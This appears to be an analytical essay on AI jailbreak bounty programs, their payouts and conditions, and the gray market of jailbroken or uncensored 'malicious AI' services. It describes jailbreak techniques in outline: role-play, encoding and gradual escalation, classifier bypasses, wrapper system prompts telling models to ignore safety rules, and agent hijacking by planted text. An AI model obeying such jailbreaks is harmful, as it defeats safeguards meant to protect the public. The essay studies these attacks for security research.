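# Whether AI jailbreak bounties can compete with gray-market demand for jailbreaks

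## Jailbreaks, bounties and the other people who want them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Some AI developers pay outside researchers to report jailbreaks, a practice borrowed from software security, where it is called a bug bounty. Sellers of unrestricted access to AI models, criminals who build chatbots for fraud or hacking, and hobbyists who trade tricks for fun also want jailbreaks. Whether bounties can compete with this demand depends on prices and on what "compete" means.

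People can jailbreak a model without access to its code. Kumari's *Explained* lists the common approaches: asking the model to play a character who is exempt from the rules, hiding a request in a translation or odd spelling, or starting with harmless questions and gradually moving toward the forbidden one. All of them exploit a conflict in the model's training, which rewards it for following instructions and also for refusing some of them. How much harm a jailbreak causes depends on what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

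### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, explains why universal jailbreaks worry developers more. It focuses on a novice trying to make a weapon, who can't check the chemistry and so needs reliably correct answers to nearly every question along the way, in enough detail to act on. A narrow jailbreak might supply one of those answers and leave the novice stuck at the next step, whereas a universal one in effect removes the model's safeguards.

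In practice, researchers test whether a jailbreak is "universal" by scoring it on a fixed list of questions, and the result depends on how they grade the answers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model and set them ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, no report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody got answers to more than six. Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight levels, described in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others. Of 339 participants, four teams won money. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak, one with a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and the other two with several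 individual jailbreaks each. A buyer would much rather have the first team's method than a set of separate jailbreaks with instructions on when to use each.

A jailbreak's severity depends on more than its breadth. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft rating system for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack capabilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (2026), raters score a jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to find. Added capability matters most, and raters measure it against what an attacker could get anyway. A jailbreak that helps knock a website offline may score zero, because black-market services already do that.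 Anthropic, which published a similar draft in July 2026, uses Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how this baseline changes. Using a jailbroken model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been serious, but finding it today scores nothing because every scanner detects it.

A jailbreak can be impressive and still be worth little, and people disagree about which ones count. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes matter more when money is involved, because the developer usually decides what earns a payment.

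### What safety classifiers add

A model's refusals are trained into the same system that the attacker is prompting, so the right prompt can overcome them. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. With classifiers in place, a jailbreak prompt must look harmless to the input classifier and still get the model to comply, and the answer must get past the output classifier while remaining readable to the attacker.

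The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built scores an answer word by word as it appears and can cut it off partway. They also trained the input classifier to catch requests for encoded answers, a likely way around the output check. In their automated tests on jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not seen in training, a model refused 14% without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These are a developer's own results from early 2025, on models it has since replaced, so they are better evidence of how the classifiers work than of how well current defenses perform.

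Developers can also set a classifier to block requests that are probably harmless, a zone that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier lands in this margin and gets something like routine debugging help. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance is probably out of reach for any developer at present, and that the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce. That aim creates a problem for bounties, because the more work a universal jailbreak takes, the fewer of them exist and the more a finder (anyone who discovers a jailbreak or a software flaw, whatever they do with it) can reasonably ask for one.

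Defenses also vary widely between models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, attacked four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. These results come from one test with one set of methods, though. Five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

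### How a bounty works

A software company with a bug bounty publishes a list of products and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. A researcher who finds such a flaw sends a description and a demonstration that the company's engineers can reproduce. The company checks the report, pays according to how serious the flaw is, and fixes it. When OpenAI raised the rewards for flaws in its own software in November 2026, it added bonuses for good reports. OpenAI said a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

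Companies adopted bounties because outsiders look in places where staff don't, and a bounty pays them only when they find something. A bounty also gives finders written permission to test, where they might otherwise face legal threats, and a reason to go to the company first. Bounties developed alongside an older custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, waits a few months for a fix and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave trace the infrastructure for this to 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports and coordinating fixes between vendors. They describe the custom as a compromise that researchers and vendors reached only after a long struggle.

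A jailbreak bounty is a developer's standing or time-limited offer to pay for reports of jailbreaks that meet its conditions. It follows the form of a software bug bounty but changes some of the terms. Anthropic's program was initially by invitation. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defined a universal jailbreak as one that could get the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a researcher applies, signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and receives a list of forbidden biological questions and free access to a copy of the guarded model. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. Participants may not discuss what they found without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem, which departs sharply from coordinated disclosure, where publication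 was part of the finder's reward.

Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in how they are fixed. An engineer can usually fix a software flaw by rewriting particular lines of code, but a jailbreak exploits something a model has learned, so the developer has to train the weakness out or train a classifier to catch it. Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure program partly because this work takes a long time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

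Many models have no jailbreak bounty, so someone who finds a jailbreak for one of them has no offer from its developer to compare with other buyers' offers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks, which requires no NDA, paid nothing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

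### The gray market

In software security, "gray market" refers to the lawful sale of undisclosed flaws, typically through an exploit broker. Brokers buy flaws from the people who find them and resell them, mostly to governments. Sales to criminals belong to the black market. Here the term is broader and includes everyone who buys or takes jailbreaks outside the developer's own channel, lawfully or not, because the developer may never hear about a jailbreak that goes to any of them.

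Sellers of jailbreak-as-a-service have the most obvious commercial interest in jailbreaks. They charge for access to a commercial AI model through an interface that applies jailbreaks for the customer, who never sees the technique and needs no skill. These sellers want a universal jailbreak because customers will make many kinds of requests, and they want it to last because every fix interrupts the service.

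Some makers of malicious chatbots, which are AI services marketed for crime, build on a jailbroken commercial model. Others don't need a jailbreak because they use an uncensored model, a downloadable one that was released without refusal training or had it removed afterwards. This alternative limits what any maker will pay for a jailbreak, at least for tasks that a free model does well enough.

Hobbyists mostly share jailbreaks for free on forums and social media, which is how the best-known ones, such as the "Do Anything Now" prompt for ChatGPT, spread. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers choose to post their findings on X rather than keep them secret under an NDA. A bigger bounty may not change their minds if they want credit.

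The case for states as customers rests more on theory than on documented purchases. Governments already buy software flaws, and a jailbreak that unlocked a leading model's hacking skills would interest the same agencies, though an agency with its own specialists might prefer to make one. Other users may also make their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Both reports are signs of demand for what jailbroken models produce, but if a group teaches its members to jailbreak, that is some evidence that it doesn't buy jailbreaks.

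The wide definition also includes lawful outlets. The security firm Gray Swan relaunched a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). 0DIN, which runs a bounty independent of the model developers, says it receives hundreds of submissions a month. If the operator passes a technique on, the developer can fix it much as if the finder had reported it directly.

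Outsiders can only estimate how large the criminal part of the market is. Anthropic pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), a bulletin from the threat-intelligence company ZeroFox, carries the company's standard caution that it cannot always verify its information independently.

### Three ways to compete

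A hypothetical freelance programmer, Dana, spends a few weekends on a commercial chatbot and finds a universal jailbreak. She can report it to the developer for the bounty, sell it to the operator of a jailbreak-as-a-service site, publish it under her own name, or keep it for her own use.

A developer outbids gray-market buyers if its bounty is worth more to the person who found the jailbreak, and that depends on more than the advertised prices. If the bounty is $20,000 and she thinks her submission has a one-in-four chance of being accepted, the offer is worth $5,000 to her, minus whatever she would pay to avoid signing an NDA. She compares that with the gray-market price, discounted for the risk of being cheated or prosecuted. She might also sell the same jailbreak to several buyers, while the bounty pays only once.

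A bounty diverts Dana when it leads her to report a jailbreak that she would otherwise have sold, published or used. If she would have emailed the developer for nothing, the bounty hasn't diverted her, even if it beat every rival price. But if she dislikes dealing with criminals, a modest bounty may divert her from a sale that would have paid more. Counting paid reports doesn't distinguish these cases, because the count doesn't include what each finder would have done without the money.

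Devaluing works by fixing the flaw a jailbreak exploits, which makes the copy that was sold worthless. Suppose Dana sells her jailbreak, and a month later a stranger independently finds the same technique and reports it. Security researchers call this rediscovery. The developer trains a classifier against the technique, and the prompt Dana sold stops working. The developer was outbid and didn't change Dana's decision to sell, but it still took her jailbreak off the market. The stranger may well be someone who would have reported the technique for free. In that case the bounty was wasted as a way to divert sales, but the report still hurt the seller.

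Fixes may reach beyond the exact prompt in a report. Anthropic describes generating artificial jailbreaks that resemble a discovered one and training a new classifier on all of them. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within weeks. By its own account, the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding work. The finding did not come through a bounty, and the figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report. The jailbreak's value to Dana's buyer depends on how much he can use it before such a fix arrives, and whether a small change to the prompt gets him past the fix.

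## What developers pay for jailbreaks, and on what conditions

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, offered up to $20,000 for software flaws but excluded model safety problems. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company argued that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to report them through a separate form. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as offering money for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI has since begun paying too, and the highest standing offer has risen from $15,000 to $50,000 in just under two years.

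### The caps since 2024

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. The offer covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had already signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety, which included a pledge to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024).

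In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) raised the cap to $25,000 for a short test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to a new program on Claude Opus 4. This offer covered weapons but no longer hacking. By March 2026 the program had become permanent and the cap was $35,000, more than double what it had been before May 2025, but Anthropic was asking only for jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

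OpenAI ran private campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its later *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Eleven weeks after that offer, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the campaign an ongoing private program. It gave no reason for the increase.

| Date | Program | Highest award | What earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
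| August 2024 | Anthropic, by invitation | $15,000 | Novel universal jailbreak, for weapons or cybersecurity |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, week-long public challenge | $20,000 | First universal jailbreak to pass eight levels on chemical weapons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, by invitation | $25,000 | Verified universal jailbreak, weapons only |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, ongoing, by application | $35,000 | Novel universal jailbreak, set biology questions |
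| April 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5, by application | $25,000 | First prompt to clear all five biology questions |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, ongoing, by application | $50,000 | Universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None advertised | No payment offered |

OpenAI's April terms reserved the $25,000 for the first full success. Anyone who later submitted an equally good technique could hope only for one of the smaller awards that OpenAI may give for partial wins. OpenAI's July announcement offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and doesn't mention being first. Every qualifying finder may now get the full sum, or the announcement may just omit a condition that is still in the rules. Until OpenAI clarifies this, a cautious finder would assume that only the first full success earns the $50,000.

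### From application to payment

Dana, the freelance programmer with a universal jailbreak, would have to apply before she could submit it for a bounty. For Anthropic's program, she would fill in a form and wait for an invitation through HackerOne. OpenAI asks for her name, affiliation and experience, and its April terms also said it would invite a vetted list of trusted biology testers. Dana has no affiliation and no record in the field, so either company may turn her down before anyone looks at the jailbreak.

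A researcher can also lose money while her application is pending, because the developer may fix the flaw or another finder may report it first. Both companies now review applications on a rolling basis, an improvement on Anthropic's first round, when researchers applied by 16 August and heard back in the fall. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes letting people without credentials prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing confidential. A language model could do the first round of grading, which would spare the developer's staff most of the extra work.

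If a company accepts Dana, she signs a non-disclosure agreement before she has earned anything. She may tell people that Anthropic's program exists and that she is in it, but she may not describe the test questions, the classifiers or the other participants. Anthropic may keep, share or publish whatever data she submits without owing her anything further. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, completion, finding and message. A public write-up can bring a freelancer clients, so even if Dana doesn't want fame, she gives up a possible source of work, whether or not she receives an award.

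Access to the model is the part of the process that most favors the researcher. Anthropic provides a free copy of the guarded model, on which she can try hundreds of variations with permission. But she has to break the version the developer has chosen. OpenAI's April terms covered GPT-5.5 only inside Codex Desktop, its coding application. After 27 July only GPT-5.6 counted, so a technique that worked only on the older model could no longer earn a bounty.

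Dana next faces the set questions, all of them about biology. She developed her jailbreak on other forbidden requests, so she only now learns whether it gets past classifiers trained to catch this subject. OpenAI wanted a single prompt that produced answers to all five questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation, which appears to rule out techniques that work over many messages. Requiring all five answers also makes the test much harder than getting any one of them. If Dana's prompt works on each question 80% of the time, independently of the others, it clears all five on a single pass about 33% of the time (0.8^5). With ten questions, the number in Sharma and colleagues' prototype test, the figure falls to 11%.

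Grading adds a different kind of risk. In its bounty for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic refuses payment if a report isn't detailed enough to reproduce the problem, but a finder can check this herself before she submits. Grading a jailbreak takes more judgment. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and it applies an internal rubric at its sole discretion. Dana isn't a biologist, so she may not be able to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one.

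Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 illustrates how much depends on the grader. One of the four winning entries passed every level, but Sharma and colleagues rated it only borderline-universal because the participant fed parts of the answer to the model on the last question and substantially reworked the prompt for some other questions. In the earlier prototype test, one report looked like a complete success until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in their own setup, which let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. They found the report useful but did not count it as a universal jailbreak.

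Anthropic also requires the jailbreak to be novel. Because the other participants have signed the same agreement, Dana cannot find out whether one of them has already reported her technique.

These risks multiply. Suppose Dana has a 50% chance of admission, her technique then has a 40% chance of handling the set questions, and a technique that does so has a 50% chance of being judged both novel and detailed enough. Her overall chance is 10%. Anthropic's $35,000 is then worth $3,500 to her, or less if the sliding scale gives her only part of it. OpenAI's $50,000 is worth $5,000 on the same odds. These probabilities are invented, but the same calculation works with any others, and it shows that developers can compete by raising either the reward or the chance of earning it. By doubling its reward, OpenAI added $2,500 to the expected payment for someone with Dana's odds. It could have added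 the same amount by keeping the old reward and admitting every applicant, though it would then have had to read many more bad reports.

### Jailbreaks that earn nothing

Neither company's biology bounty will pay for a jailbreak that gets a model to write malware but fails on biology. Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 when the model returned from a government-ordered suspension. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks "for our review" and names no sum, which fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's finding that this channel paid nothing. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (Alonso, 2026) nevertheless calls the program a bug bounty and describes HackerOne as a place where researchers report flaws and collect rewards.

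The finder gets attention instead. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock, and that it will start deploying countermeasures immediately if it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Without an NDA, Dana can also talk about her work. That may suit a researcher who wants credit, but it does little for someone with a cash offer elsewhere. Jailbreaks for fraud are even further from what the paid programs cover. Anthropic says its cyber classifiers don't cover scams or malware-free social engineering, though it blocks some of these uses by other means.

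OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty doesn't buy jailbreaks either. It mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that browse the web or operate software on a user's behalf, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. OpenAI will pay, for example, if text planted by an attacker reliably hijacks an agent and makes it leak the user's data. It will not pay for getting a model to break its content policy if no further harm follows. Quinn puts the top reward at $7,500.

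OpenAI's reason has hardly changed since 2023. The forum post quotes the company as calling disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Yet OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for jailbreaks that produce disallowed biology content, so it evidently thinks reports are useful when the potential harm is serious enough.

For agent hijacking, OpenAI also requires that the behavior be reproducible at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that a terrorist group would need only one success. The objection has some merit, since an attack that works one time in ten takes ten attempts on average, which a script can make in minutes. But a developer can watch for accounts that repeatedly set off its classifiers, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, so an attacker using an unreliable technique is more likely to be noticed. Engineers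 also need to reproduce a flaw to know whether they have fixed it. A 50% threshold still seems too high for the most dangerous outputs, where even one success in ten would worry a developer.

The forum post gives rare figures for what a program like this has paid. As of June 2026, OpenAI had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and the average payout over the latest three months was $250, the program's minimum. These numbers come from the post's reading of the program page and have no second source. They also concern agent flaws and similar problems, so they don't show what a biology jailbreak earns. Still, if they are right, the average recent award was a thirtieth of the advertised maximum. The post favors the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already robust, but it also suggests that few people may have known about the program, or that OpenAI may have been defining valid reports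 narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

Google, which also excludes jailbreaks, caps its rewards for other AI flaws at $20,000, according to the same post.

### The price of a software flaw

OpenAI pays more for the most serious flaws in its software. In March 2025 it raised the maximum payment from $20,000 to $100,000, describing the increase as a commitment to rewarding "high-impact security research". In November 2026 it added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000.

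But comparing $172,000 with $50,000 exaggerates the difference. Help Net Security reports that a critical flaw in ChatGPT or another core product normally earns a base award of up to $30,000, and only exceptional flaws qualify for as much as $100,000. Before bonuses, a universal biology jailbreak therefore pays more than most critical software flaws and half the maximum for an exceptional one.

Software researchers have a bigger advantage in the other terms. OpenAI publishes reward ranges by severity and runs a five-tier loyalty program with larger bonuses at the higher tiers. In November it applied new ranges to reports still awaiting a decision and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. Someone who finds several flaws a year can therefore forecast an income and is partly protected if rewards rise soon after they report a flaw. For jailbreaks, OpenAI advertises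 one prize and awards partial wins at its discretion, which makes it hard to plan a year's work around the program.

### What an hour of jailbreaking has paid

Expected income also depends on how long a jailbreak takes to find, and the best public figures are from Anthropic's challenge of February 2025. Sharma and colleagues put the total effort at about 3,700 hours across 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic paid out $55,000, which is $162 per participant, or just under $15 an hour, about the minimum wage in several American states.

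The average would have been lower, about $8 an hour, if Anthropic had paid only the prizes it promised. It had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Two other participants passed every level without qualifying for either prize, and Anthropic chose to pay them a total of $25,000. The true average may also be lower because the participant count seems to leave out anyone who tried the first question and failed. Anthropic's chart shows all 339 participants passing it.

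Hardly anyone earned the average. The successful entries got through on the sixth and seventh days, and everyone else got nothing. The winners earned far more than $15 an hour. Valen Tagliabue, the first to pass all eight levels, made at least $89 an hour even if he worked sixteen hours a day for the whole week (112 hours). Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who won the $20,000 as a team, each earned at least as much on the same assumption. These rates don't count the time the winners had already spent learning to jailbreak models. The challenge was decently paid work for people with their skills, but the typical entrant did it as an unpaid hobby. Many entrants seem to have been content with that, since Anthropic did not announce the prizes until two days after the challenge began.

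The earlier prototype test was harder on its participants. Only 183 of the people Sharma and colleagues invited were active during its two months. Using usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports of their time, the researchers estimated that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Pay depended on each participant's success rate, with a maximum of $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. If one person had found one, that award would have raised average pay across all participants by about $3 an hour. The prototype was also too strict for Anthropic to sell because it refused too many harmless questions, so part of the difficulty came from a defense that no gray-market customer would face.

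Anthropic has since replaced the models and classifiers used in both tests, and the maximum bounties have risen. If finding one universal jailbreak still took 3,700 hours of combined work, the $20,000 top prize of 2025 would pay $5.40 an hour, Anthropic's current $35,000 maximum about $9.50, and OpenAI's $50,000 about $13.50.

But the work has probably become slower too. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in September 2024 clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Five months later, the defense in Anthropic's challenge held out for five days against hundreds of people. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later paper on an improved version of that defense, reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks in which nobody got all eight target questions answered as fully as an undefended model would answer them. This is weaker evidence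 than it sounds, because at the challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours would produce none more often than not. Anthropic also said on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but the public had used the model for only three days by then.

The challenge was easier than real jailbreaking in at least two ways. Participants learned almost at once whether they had succeeded, because an automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have patched them as attacks came in. A finder without those advantages would probably need more hours.

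A bounty can be too small to justify searching for a jailbreak but large enough to persuade someone who already has one to submit it. If Dana values her time at $75 an hour and expects to need 100 hours, she should begin only if her chance of winning is better than 21% for a $35,000 bounty, or 15% for $50,000. At the 10% chance in the earlier example, neither program is worth her time. Once she has a working jailbreak, she has already put in the hours, so her decision depends only on whether claiming the bounty is worth more to her than her other options. The present caps therefore suit people who jailbreak models anyway, and specialists with much better odds than hers.

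### Gray Swan's contest

A skilled jailbreaker can also earn money without dealing with a developer directly. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest had $300,000 in prizes, more than five times what Anthropic paid out in February 2025. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, so Meta and Google helped pay for attacks on AI safeguards even though their own programs exclude jailbreaks.

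Dana's universal jailbreak wouldn't have won money in the contest as it stood. Kahn describes a competition in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an AI agent will read during a task. The attacker wants to hijack someone else's agent, whereas a jailbreaker wants forbidden answers for himself. Many of the same tricks work for both, but contestants had to build an attack for a particular scenario, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November.

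Gray Swan's public competitions are easier to enter than a biology bounty. Gray Swan runs beginners' challenges between the big competitions, gives out training certificates, and invites its best performers to join real testing projects. These invitations may matter more than the prizes, because a steady stream of contracts is worth more to a freelancer than a small chance at $50,000. The most sensitive work is still closed to newcomers. Gray Swan runs private contests for the leading developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and admits only vetted people who have signed non-disclosure agreements.

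Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because hijacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The best performer in his company's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for it. The contest's online community has about 15,000 members, and he says it has taken a lot of work to keep it from shrinking.

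## What sellers of unrestricted AI access offer and charge

Someone who pays for "AI without limits" on a criminal forum may get any of several products, only some of which depend on a jailbreak. Some services are wrappers, which pass the customer's requests to a commercial model along with instructions to ignore its rules. Others run on an uncensored model that the seller downloaded for free. Some sellers hand over a stolen account for a commercial service, and some take the money and deliver nothing. Most advertised subscriptions cost between $8 and $200 a month, and customers can rarely tell from the price which product they will get.

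### What the customer is actually using

Kriminal, which sells on the open web and turns up in Google searches, is a wrapper around other companies' models. *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, by ThreatDown, the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, traces it to SpaceXAI's Grok. The operators rent models through OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, according to SC Media's *Kriminal AI service bypasses guardrails by renting legitimate AI models*. They add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's message) telling the model to disregard its safety policies. SC Media also lists Claude among the rented models, but the evidence for that is weaker, because SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* notes that Claude appears in Kriminal's code without any sign of how the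 operators got access to it.

A wrapper needs a jailbreak, but an old, simple one is enough if the model behind it is easy to jailbreak. The security company Cato Networks found that two services sold as WormGPT on BreachForums, a criminal forum, used system prompts to jailbreak their models. One ran on Grok and the other on Mixtral, a free model from the French company Mistral. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato said that the sellers had just told the models how to behave and had not exploited a vulnerability in them, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

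FAR.AI's test found that Grok is cheap to break, which may explain its popularity with these sellers. A seller offering a better-defended model would have to find or buy a jailbreak that gets past its classifiers. Using a model with weaker defenses costs less, and it may be good enough for writing phishing emails.

SpaceXAI could look for a wrapper's system prompt in its traffic and cancel the operator's access, though Simonovich expects each side to keep adapting to the other. Kriminal's operators can also switch to another vendor, and each vendor sees only its own part of the service.

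According to Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), uncensored models appeal to sellers because a model on the seller's own server keeps answering, while a jailbroken version of ChatGPT or Claude stops working when the developer patches it. One example is Luciferus, which the security company Sophos describes in *Devil's advocate?*. Sophos researchers found it advertised in August 2026 and suspect, with low confidence, that it runs on Qwen, a family of free models from Alibaba. When they asked its cheapest tier for a program to control someone else's computer remotely, it supplied the code, which they did not run.

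Some sellers treat reliance on a jailbreak as a defect to hide. Kriminal's operators describe it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but ThreatDown found that it is one. The creator of Xanthorox, one of the most expensive services, also says that it runs on custom-built models and needs no outside provider, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Customers of these services seem to want a tool that won't stop working next month and whose use no American company can log. If so, a seller has little reason to pay much for a jailbreak when an uncensored model can do the same job.

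Other services barely work. The security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined another WormGPT and found that it ran on Mistral-7B, a small free model. They also found that the seller had made up the claim that it could produce viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the research, quotes an analyst who says that people who buy tools for cyberattacks are unlikely to go to the police to get their money back.

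### The market in 2023

The first systematic study of these services gives a baseline from when the trade was about six months old. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 keywords related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023, filtered them with GPT-4, and checked the remainder by hand. They found only 25 listings for malicious AI services, covering 14 services from 11 vendors.

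The researchers then tried to get access to the 14 services and obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites promised to email access automatically, but received nothing. Forum users had made similar complaints about WormGPT and FraudGPT. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, grew suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to sell.

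Of the nine services the researchers were able to use, four relied on jailbreak prompts. Another four ran on models that would answer without one. Three of these used older OpenAI models with weak safeguards, and one used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. The ninth, BadGPT, passed requests to GPT-3.5 without bypassing its safeguards and performed badly. So even in 2023, when commercial models were much easier to jailbreak, half of the working services did not need jailbreaks.

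Lin and colleagues report prices from $5 to $199 a month and say that services based on jailbreak prompts were often cheaper than those built on tuned models. Their price table supports this only loosely. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which used jailbreaks, cost ten units of a forum's own currency, while WormGPT, whose seller claimed a tuned model, cost €109 a month. But XXXGPT also used a jailbreak and cost $90 a month, and DarkGPT, which didn't need a jailbreak, cost 78 cents for 50 messages. The researchers couldn't inspect WormGPT, and with so few services, the pattern could easily be chance.

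Higher prices also didn't reliably mean better quality. Code from BadGPT, which cost $120 a month, compiled 22% of the time, while code from Evil-GPT, which cost $10, compiled 57% of the time. Asked to write attacks on two specific known flaws, the nine services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Volunteers recognized 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before ChatGPT.

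The study's best-known number is WormGPT's revenue, which Lin and colleagues put at $28,325. They counted 84 payments to two of the seller's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Their total is probably too high. The payments came to 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, which were worth only about $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's prices. The study values the bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542, roughly the price of one whole coin of each in early autumn. The researchers seem to have added these two prices together without multiplying them by the amounts received.

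The multiplication gives about $10,200, or $121 per payment, very close to WormGPT's monthly price of €109. The published total would imply an average payment of $337. The lower total works out to about $5,600 a month, a decent income for one person but a small budget for buying jailbreaks. It covers only the two addresses the researchers found, so the seller may have earned more elsewhere.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services that the researchers had used were still running. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on. WormGPT's seller had closed it, blaming media attention.

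The study gives no evidence that the sellers paid for their jailbreaks. The researchers extracted part of the prompt behind EscapeGPT, which cost $64.98 a month, and found that it resembled a prompt already posted on a public website. They also found 198 free chatbots that would produce malicious material on two legitimate hosting platforms, Poe and FlowGPT, and 127 of the jailbreak prompts behind these chatbots were publicly visible. Sellers could therefore get jailbreak prompts, the main part of their product, for free.

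### Free models as a substitute

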